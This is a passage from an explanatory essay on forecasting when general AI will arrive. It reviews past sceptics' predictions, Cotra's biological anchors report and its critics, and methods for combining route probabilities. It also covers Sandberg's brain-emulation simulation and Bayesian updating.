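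That guess was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers, including on tasks of this kind. Minsky and Papert replied in a 1988 edition that success on small problems did not show that the method would work on large ones. The objection was fair, and nobody answered it convincingly until the ImageNet result of 2012, which came from a network with about 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

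Many accounts blame Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* for the collapse of funding for neural networks in the 1970s. Historians dispute how much it mattered, because funders had already begun to favour symbolic AI.

### Dreyfus on symbolic AI

Symbolic AI had impressive early results in logic, algebra and games. In 1965 one of its founders, Herbert Simon, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed in a report for RAND that year, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He compared the field's claims of progress to those of someone who climbs a tree and claims to be closer to the moon.

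Dreyfus argued that people cope with everyday life by noticing what matters in a situation, which they can do because they have bodies, needs and long practice, and not by consulting rules. Any attempt to write this ability down, he said, needs more rules to say when the first ones apply. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tested the opposite view. Its staff entered tens of millions of common-sense statements by hand over four decades, but the system did not become generally intelligent. Programs that encoded the knowledge of specialists, such as doctors, worked in narrow fields but failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen.

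Dreyfus's verdict on hand-written rules as a route to general AI has held up well. His argument about chess has held up less well, because a machine can sometimes match human results without using human methods. He was right that chess programs did not play as people do, but IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by searching an enormous number of positions.

Dreyfus's claim about bodies has held up less well. He doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. AAAI's 2025 chapter on embodied AI similarly argues that text omits the mundane knowledge everyone shares, which an agent can get only by interacting with the world. Yet language models trained mostly on text now answer a wide range of common-sense questions. Physical skill remains a weakness, so a narrower version of the claim may still be right.

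### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of brain tissue. In 2009 he said that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as a flagship research programme, with an expected budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

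In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission objecting that the Human Brain Project was too narrow, badly governed and at serious risk of missing its goals. Hundreds more signed later. Peter Dayan, one of the critics, called large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature". A mediation committee upheld many of the complaints, and the project replaced its leadership and moved towards building shared research tools.

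The critics' main prediction was right. In 2015 Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, whose wiring the team had mostly inferred from statistical rules. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without producing a working simulation of a human brain, after spending about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the EU. It did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain, neuromorphic computers, models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, and a research platform called EBRAINS.

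This outcome refutes only the claim that these particular programmes would succeed. It is much weaker evidence that emulation is unaffordable or impossible, because neither project had a synapse-level map of the brain it was modelling. Neither was attempting a minimal brain emulation under the 2025 definition. The failure counts against proposals to simulate a large brain first and collect the missing measurements later.

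### Sorting the mistakes

Minsky and Papert's theorem about networks with one trainable layer is still true. The mistake was to extend it by intuition to versions of the same approach with several trainable layers. LeCun's failed prediction about the object on a pushed table was a similar mistake. An assessor can guard against this by writing down exactly which system the limit applies to, then identifying the smallest change that would escape it. For the two-input problem, that change was adding two hidden units.

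Simon made the opposite mistake of treating working components as a working route. Programs that proved theorems were real achievements, but they relied on people to supply the right symbols and rules, and the hard part was doing without that help. Markram's promise had the same weakness. A model of a small piece of cortex shows that software can simulate detailed neurons, but not that anyone knows how to set the properties of 86 billion of them. In both cases, a list of requirements would have shown which ones the demonstration had not met.

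A missing ingredient is harder to recognise in advance when it is simply more of something. In 1988 nobody could show that backpropagation would work on large problems, because the necessary computers and labelled images did not exist. More data and computing power later made the largest difference, though engineers also improved the training methods. A sceptic could have avoided the error by claiming only that backpropagation would not work at any size that could be tested at the time. But scale does not always supply what is missing, since adding tens of millions of statements to Cyc did not make it general.

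These famous cases cannot show how often experts are wrong. People remember the sceptics who dismissed neural networks because neural networks later succeeded, and they remember the Human Brain Project because it cost so much. Hardly anybody writes about a researcher who correctly judged an obscure proposal hopeless. Suppose that sceptics reject 100 routes and are wrong about ten. If all ten mistakes become famous, along with only five of the 90 correct verdicts, sceptics will have been wrong in two-thirds of the famous cases, although their real error rate was 10 percent. Estimating the real rate would require a list of proposals drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

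## The biological anchors forecast: from a compute estimate to a date

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, sets out every step from a judgment about viability to a predicted year, whereas expert surveys produce dates without showing how respondents reached them. The report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, and enough time has passed to check some of its inputs.

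Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI if many copies were running. Answering this requires estimating how much training compute the model would need with the methods of 2020 and how quickly that amount will become affordable.

### Six guesses at the training compute

A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used to guess how much training compute general AI needs. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

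10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra multiplied this estimate by about 1,000, partly because current networks need far more data than a person does, and partly because artefacts usually take more energy to produce than their natural counterparts. She also ruled out the lowest values, since companies had already done training runs of nearly 10²⁴ FLOP without producing transformative AI. The median rose to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

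The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal's brain since the first neurons. Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the arithmetic:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The last factor is an estimate for a nematode worm. These worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed and ask what it would cost to train a neural network of similar power. Cotra allowed the network 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and about one parameter for every 10 of those FLOP, or 10¹⁵ parameters. She then used measured patterns in machine learning to estimate how much data a network of that size needs. The result is roughly

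training compute = H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience are needed to determine whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback takes a second on a slot machine but might take ten years when founding a company. Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative model would need and considered this the report's largest uncertainty. She divided the possible horizons into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years).

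The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumes a long horizon. The idea behind it is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible brains. Epoch AI published a summary of the report in 2022, with feedback from Cotra, that gives these medians and weights:

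| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these, because all are much too low | Higher | 10% |

Alexander's explainer swaps the weights for the short and long horizons. It also gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP for the three neural network anchors, but these figures correspond to the shortest horizon in each range instead of the middle.

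### Where viability enters

Each anchor is an amount of computation that Cotra assumes would be enough. She acknowledges this in a passage of the report that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She assumes there that the "big model path" is possible at all because local search, which improves something by small steps as natural selection and gradient descent do, is feasible in theory. Tom Davidson is more explicit in his 2023 extension of the model, also for Open Philanthropy. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train general AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with that compute.

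So the forecast assumes that known methods would succeed with enough resources, and uses the anchors to estimate when those resources will become affordable. The evolution anchor gives this assumption some support, since a search as large as evolution's has worked once, but the observation selection effect described earlier weakens that support. The 10⁴¹ figure also covers only the animals' brains, and rerunning evolution would require simulating the world they lived in as well.

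The 10 percent for "none of these" covers the chance that every anchor is too low. It is not meant to cover the chance that general AI needs something no amount of computation could supply, such as a learning rule nobody has found. Readers who take that possibility seriously should lower the forecast. The report gives a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2050, or 52 percent if one of the anchors is about right. Someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that known methods would suffice should therefore put this route's chance of success by 2050 at about 31 percent (60 percent of 52 percent).

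### From FLOP to a year

Three growth terms determine when a training run becomes affordable:

- Algorithms improve, so the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

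A rough calculation for 2050 shows how they combine. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020 and would produce $51 trillion in 2050 if it grew by 3 percent a year, as Cotra assumed. Spending would have reached its limit by then, about $510 billion. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and after 12 halvings of the price it would buy 4 × 10²⁰:

5.1 × 10¹¹ dollars × 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

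If algorithms had become a thousand times more efficient, this much compute would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is enough for the medium-horizon anchor but not the long-horizon one.

Cotra's full calculation uses a wide spread of values around each anchor. It gives an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chances in the first few years, when data or testing might hold developers back. She also thought it probably underestimated them late in the century, when someone would probably have found another path.

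Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in prices, and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weaker evidence of a robust forecast than it seems, because faster algorithms bring the date forward and most of the other changes push it back, so they partly cancelled. Varying one input at a time would have shown more clearly which of them mattered.

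### Yudkowsky: the brain's budget is the wrong quantity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay in dialogue form. It begins with Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive around 2010, when he thought supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

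A defender of Cotra can say that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a brain but left out what was needed to train it, and that she corrected this mistake. Yudkowsky thinks there is a more basic error. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec could graph only the first. We can't work out how much computing power a different design, built by people with different knowledge, will need from what evolution needed or what a brain uses.

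Yudkowsky compares forecasting general AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy differently, and Yudkowsky expects their use of computation to differ as much.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cotra, because scaling laws link a neural network's error to its training compute, and nothing similar links intelligence to a 20-watt power supply. But while scaling laws are a reason to extrapolate from existing neural networks, they don't show that the extrapolation should end at an estimate based on the brain.

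Yudkowsky also argues that estimates of this kind are predictably too high. In about 2006, someone online calculated that evolution had used roughly 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concluded that general AI was far off. Gradient descent then turned out to find capable networks with vastly less compute. Developers keep looking for methods that need less compute and rarely forget the ones they have, so the best method known today should need more compute than the one that eventually works.

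The essay is least charitable when Yudkowsky invokes Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always predict human-level AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report fits this rule, with a median of 2050. When Cotra's side of the dialogue mentions that algorithms get twice as efficient every two to three years, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which adjustable number had produced such a conventional answer.

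### Karnofsky: a bound on the date

Karnofsky agrees with many of the criticisms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by blind trial and error on enormous tasks, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. He still considers the calculation useful because it describes a wasteful method that might work. If developers could afford that method by 2060, after 40 years of looking for a cheaper one, he would find it mildly surprising if nobody had succeeded. He has put the probability of transformative AI at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

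This argument needs the wasteful method to work, and the two sides disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized network built and trained like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not far from GPT would be a strong contender. Events have favoured Karnofsky so far, since the successors of those networks now prove famous conjectures. However, they also use reasoning training and tools, and Yudkowsky's guess was about networks trained the way GPT-3 was.

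Yudkowsky's essay acknowledges a problem with his own position. If known methods might never work, 2050 could be too early, so he could not call it predictably too late on the same grounds. In the dialogue, he revised his claim into two separate ones, that the method provides very little information about the date and that he expects general AI sooner than Cotra does.

They also interpret the history differently. Karnofsky finds Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive, given that the technology had no roadmap at the time and most people thought it was nowhere close. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, likewise says that brain-based forecasts have "a surprisingly good track record". Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both used the method around 2000 to predict general AI in the late 2020s. But the same account mentions that Moravec moved his date to 2040 in 1999,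 so his record depends on which forecast one counts.

Early arrival would not refute an upper bound on the arrival date, but Karnofsky also said he would not have much sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent. Many forecasters now put it above 50 percent, including some who use Cotra's model with updated numbers.

### The lifetime anchor and brain-inspired AI

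Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, for two main reasons. It doesn't fit measurements of how much data neural networks need. It also implies that a company could have trained a transformative model by 2020 for between $30 million and $1 billion, and rich companies had not done so.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes replies that neither reason applies if the brain uses a different learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. A brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as a brain, regardless of how much today's networks need. And a company cannot run an undiscovered algorithm, however much money it has.

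Byrnes also rejects the multiplication by 1,000. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into the FLOP a computer would need to match them, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes compares this to estimating energy use. A computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. That figure already includes the inefficiency of human machines, so it would be wrong to multiply it by another 1,000 to account for it. For compute, he expects the right factor to be well below one, because the algorithm could run without simulated neurons.

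That leaves 10²⁴ FLOP or less, which cost about $10 million at 2019 prices. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, with about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 140 days on the same equipment if the new algorithm could be divided among as many chips. According to Epoch AI, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the lifetime figure, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

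If Byrnes's assumptions are right, the compute for brain-inspired AI has been affordable for years, so neither the anchor nor Cotra's growth terms can predict when it will arrive. The date depends on when somebody discovers the algorithm, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph. The anchor is still useful for judging whether the route is affordable.

### What the growth terms missed

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's 2023 version let AI speed up AI research, which brought the median forward by about ten years, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applies most of that analysis to Cotra's forecast. The comparison concerns effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods. According to the review, Cotra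 and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, as physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Cotra's middle anchors are around 10³³. The time needed to close that gap of ten orders of magnitude is

10 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 18 years, or 10 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10 years.

The first gives 2038 and the second 2030, the same year that Crox got by putting the new numbers into Davidson's full model.

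The lower rate, a factor of 3.6 a year, probably overstates Cotra's long-run assumptions, because it closes the gap in 2038, well before her median. Her annual growth factors for the years after 2025 are 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for prices and 1.3 to 1.4 for algorithms, which multiply to only about 2.5. At that rate the gap closes in 25 years, in 2045, and growth slows further once spending reaches its limit. The forecast was therefore probably further from the measured rate than the review suggests. However, the measured rate covers only a few years, and limits on chips and money may prevent it from continuing until 2030.

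Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, but Epoch AI measured 200 percent. Correcting that number alone would raise the yearly growth factor from 3.6 to about 8.3 and close the gap in 11 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three other estimates that agree with the faster rate. They imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

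Cotra warned readers about this input, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built. But that assumption explains only part of the error, because even halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain each year.

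The larger problem was that the target, matching AlexNet, had become easy. Later research found that measured efficiency gains can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, had seen something similar in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold. Software matters much more if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs barely improve however much computing power they get.

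A few critics noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed numbers rather than ranges. Yudkowsky also aimed his jibe about an adjustable number at the algorithms forecast, though Cotra had hardly any other research to use.

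### Did the anchors matter?

Nobody can check the anchors against the compute that general AI actually requires until it exists. But the measured growth rate shows how much the forecast date depends on the choice of anchor. The table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and gives the year when effective compute would reach each anchor if the growth rate stayed constant.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
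|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

On the favourable reading, the method worked but one input was wrong. In 2020 Cotra expected that progress would come mainly from training larger networks, that algorithmic gains would act like extra compute, and that progress could continue without a new paradigm. Alexander thinks all of this has held up, whereas Yudkowsky expected a change of paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra did not know which anchor to trust, so she spread her weight widely and put the most on the medium horizon, and on this view that choice still looks reasonable.

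The other reading is that almost any large compute estimate would have given a similar date. At the measured rate, each order of magnitude takes about a year, so the short- and long-horizon anchors are only about five years apart, though one is 100,000 times the other. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low ones cancel out. Someone could have guessed 10³³ FLOP without any biological reasoning and got the same date. Alexander says it is still hard to tell whether the model worked as intended or was lucky.

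The second reading seems closer to the truth about the date. Most of the shift from 2050 to 2030 comes from the growth terms, which are based on trends in chips, spending and software, not biology. The anchors were more useful for judging viability, because they gave people in 2020 a reason to think the requirement might be within reach this century, even though the largest training run was then ten orders of magnitude below the middle of the range.

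An anchor also loses support if effective compute passes it and general AI doesn't appear. Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 and is now around 10²⁹ FLOP, without producing general AI. That counts against the lifetime anchor for current methods, though not for the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes has in mind. The horizon anchors are harder to test. Alexander compares them with METR's time horizons and concludes that a horizon of seconds is ruled out, but METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while Cotra's H is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Today's models learn mostly from predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost at once, yet they can finish tasks that take a person hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks better than Cotra feared.

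Effective compute is uncertain over such a range. If the gain from better algorithms depends on how hard the task is, no single multiplier can convert the compute of a 2026 training run into its 2020 equivalent, and the figure of 10²⁹ FLOP could be wrong by orders of magnitude. At the measured growth rate, an error of two orders of magnitude would shift the date by about two years.

Later forecasters have kept the growth trends but replaced the biological estimates. Epoch AI's model combines Cotra's trends in spending, prices and algorithms with a different estimate of the compute required. The AI Futures Project now extrapolates METR's time horizons, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model still has an uncertain threshold, measured in hours of work instead of FLOP, because its forecasters have to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete before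 it can replace a company's programmers.

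## Combining judgements about several routes into one forecast

Cotra's calculation covers only one route, training ever larger networks. A forecast of general AI by any route also has to include emulation, brain-inspired AI and anything else that might work.

As before, a route's chance of producing general AI by year t is v × F(t), where v is the chance that it is viable and F(t) the chance that somebody completes it by then if it is. If the routes are independent, so that the fate of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing. General AI arrives if at least one succeeds:

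P(general AI by t) = 1 − (1 − v₁F₁(t)) × (1 − v₂F₂(t)) × (1 − v₃F₃(t)) × …

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | v | F(t) | v × F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The combined chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.982, or 44 percent. Route C is the most likely to be viable but adds the least to the total, which would be 43 percent without it. Two people could therefore disagree completely about whether C can work and still make nearly the same forecast.

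Forecasters seem to see emulation similarly. As of October 2025, 434 people answering Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site, together gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The site's median date for a full emulation of a human brain was November 2073. The 1 percent mostly reflects how late they expect emulation to arrive, and is little evidence of whether it is possible.

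The values of v need not add up to 1, because several routes may be viable. Cotra's weights had to, because her anchors were alternative estimates of a single quantity. The formula leaves out any route that nobody has proposed yet. If an assessor gives unknown routes a 5 percent chance of success by year t, the total rises to 47 percent.

### Routes that share chips, funding and assumptions

Routes to general AI are not independent. Most of them need chips and investors, so a war that halted chip production in Taiwan would delay most of them at once. Also, if Penrose were right that the brain does something no computer can, every digital route would fail.

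Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a shock that stops every route before year t. If the assessor chose the values of F on the assumption that no such shock would happen, the combined chance falls to 0.8 × 44, or 35 percent. But if the values already allow for the shock, each route must have a better chance when there isn't one. Dividing by 0.8 gives 50, 6.25 and 2.25 percent, and the total is

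0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9375 × 0.9775) = 0.43.

This is almost the same as before, because route A accounts for most of the total. Whatever the dependence between the routes, the total must lie between the chance of the best route (40 percent) and the sum of all three (46.8 percent). Dependence matters much more when several routes have similar prospects. If each had a 30 percent chance, the total could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. It would be 66 percent if the routes were independent, and 60 percent if they were exposed to the same shock as before, with its effect already included in the 30 percent figures.

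The total equals the sum only if no two routes could both succeed by year t. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses among projects of which at most one can work. When at most one project can work, a failure makes the remaining ones more promising, whereas a failure from a shared cause makes them less promising. Their assumption doesn't fit routes to general AI, because more than one route could be viable.

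Routes can also help each other. For example, AI tools already speed up the tracing of neurons. If such tools raised F for route C from 0.02 to 0.10, the combined chance would rise from 44 to 48 percent. But this help counts only if it comes before general AI exists, so an emulation that only general AI could finish would not make general AI any more likely.

Emulation research may in turn help other routes to general AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project that solved 5 to 95 percent of emulation's problems would probably advance other kinds of AI, because it is easier to extract some of the brain's abilities than to copy all of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the effect much lower. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring forward advanced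 AI by about a day, mainly because neuroscience has contributed little to recent machine learning. It also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and saves five years, which averages to one year saved per decade, a figure the essay calls generous. Anyone who thinks today's networks lack a principle that the brain uses should expect more help from emulation research than the essay does.

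### Turning a list of requirements into v

One successful route is enough to produce general AI, but a route succeeds only if all its requirements are met. Their chances therefore multiply:

v = P(R₁) × P(R₂ if R₁ is met) × P(R₃ if R₁ and R₂ are met) × …

In an invented example for emulation, imaging a human brain has a 90 percent chance of success, tracing its neurons 90 percent, inferring how its cells behave and learn 50 percent, running the model affordably 80 percent, and connecting it to a body 95 percent. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Their product, v, is about 31 percent. The 50 percent figure lowers v most, and v can never be higher than the lowest figure.

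Now suppose the assessor splits the 50 percent entry into four: the strength of synapses, the effects of chemicals that spread between cells, the role of glia, and the rules of learning. Each looks fairly promising, so the assessor gives each 70 percent. Multiplying them gives 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, and v falls from 31 to 15 percent, although the assessor has learned nothing new about brains.

The mistake is to multiply the four figures as if the steps were independent. All four may depend on whether a cell's structure and molecules reveal how it behaves. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that they do, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance of success. Otherwise, each has a 32.5 percent chance. The overall chance for each step is still 70 percent, but the chance that all four succeed is

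0.6 × 0.95⁴ + 0.4 × 0.325⁴ = 0.49,

which brings v back to 30 percent.

Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent overall. Trump won, though one upset does not prove that 2 percent was wrong. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the later ones should be higher. Similarly, if somebody has mapped a whole human brain, a large, well-funded field is probably working on the next step.

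Long lists of steps also tend to leave out alternative ways to complete a step. If two independent methods each have a 70 percent chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 percent.

Too few steps can cause the opposite error. Sarma and colleagues report a complaint that detailed AI scenarios can combine individually plausible steps into an implausible whole. An assessor can guard against both errors by estimating v twice, once from a short list of steps and once from a long one. If the results differ widely, at least one of the conditional probabilities is wrong.

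### Sandberg's simulation of when emulation might arrive

A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so its date is the latest of the three. For each scenario, the program works as follows:

1. It picks a level of biological detail, usually close to detailed electrical models of neurons, and looks up the computing power required.
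2. It picks a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. It picks a future trend in computing power per dollar by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough computing power.
4. It picks a date within 30 years of 2014 for the start of serious work on scanning whole brains.
5. It adds a scanning time that averages ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, and a much more variable time for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30. Both count from the same start date, so a late start delays both.

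Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Emulation arrived before 2064 in half of the scenarios where it arrived at all, before 2053 in a quarter of them and before 2040 in only 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

In another 20 percent of all scenarios, computers never become good enough. The 2064 median excludes these scenarios, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. That figure still doesn't account for the possibility that neuroscientists never learn to turn a scan into a working model, the chance of which Sandberg thought nobody could estimate.

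Sarma and colleagues credit an estimate of about 50 percent by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but it appears to come from the 2014 model. Earlier versions of the paper on that model gave 2059, which became 2064 when Sandberg switched to different computing data. Sarma and colleagues also omit the condition "if it ever arrives", which makes the estimate sound more optimistic than it was.

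The result depends heavily on the assumed trend in computing.

| Trend in computing | Scenarios in which hardware is never good enough | Median date if emulation arrives | Overall chance by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data | 20% | 2064 | 40% |
| S-curve, older data | 51% | 2059 | 25% |
| Steady exponential growth | None | 2115 | 50% |

The older data give the earliest median but also the highest chance that emulation never arrives. Quoting only the median date would make the more pessimistic of the two S-curve versions look more optimistic than the other.

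Robin Hanson's *Computing cost floor soon* objects to the S-curve because it has the cost of computing permanently stop falling by about 2040. Hanson also finds it implausible that a project's budget would never grow. Sandberg's exponential version removes the cost floor, but it follows the slower long-run trend instead of the faster growth after 2000, which makes the median date 51 years later.

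The budget limit now looks too low, since AI companies spend far more than $1 billion on hardware. If simple neuron models are good enough, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the time allowed for neuroscience, which Sandberg acknowledged was a guess.

### Could emulation arrive in time to matter?

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulation will almost certainly come after general AI. For emulation developed without help from general AI, it broadly accepts Schons's estimate of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Schons allows a further ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The essay expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

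AI might speed up neuroscience before then. Schons expects some steps to become dramatically faster but doubts that the speedup will extend across a long series of them, because many involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. Schons also estimates how long the remaining work would take if general AI already existed.

| Step | Time | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
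|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Choosing experiments, improving simulations | Growing neurons for 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Analysing the scan | Scanning the brain and checking behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Tracing neurons | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

These steps mostly have to happen in order. The essay estimates that they would take about six months in total if everything goes right, and could easily take more than a year. AI would save the most work in correcting the traced neurons. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts needed for a sample of human cortex, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, which AI might eliminate. But scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes, and scanning it in three months would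 take 64,000. Somebody would have to build them during the earlier steps.

The figure for learning the rules is the least secure. According to the essay, nobody has tried to work out the full rules of change for even one type of neuron. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion, but the number needed is unknown. The 3 to 12 months therefore look more like a best case than a forecast. Forecasters on a Metaculus question opened by the user will_aldred (2024) were less optimistic. As of November 2025, they gave human mind uploading a 1 percent chance of happening within five years of general AI, though some may simply have doubted that anyone would want to do it.

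Emulations would also be expensive. The essay's central estimate is that one would need 20,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, about 40 times as much as hiring a senior professional. According to the essay, emulations would be useful mainly if governments agreed to halt AI development for long enough to build them. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10 percent, and the chance that such a halt would be politically possible, if they were useful, also at 10 percent. The chance of both is therefore 1 percent. These are rough guesses, but they can be multiplied because the second is conditional on the first.

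If the essay is right, emulation should barely change a forecast of when general AI first arrives, even if the forecaster is confident that emulation is viable.

### Updating after a failed test

A forecast should change as results come in. Let a be the chance that a test fails even though the route is viable, and b the chance that it fails if the route is not. Bayes' rule gives the new value of v after a failure:

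new v = v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

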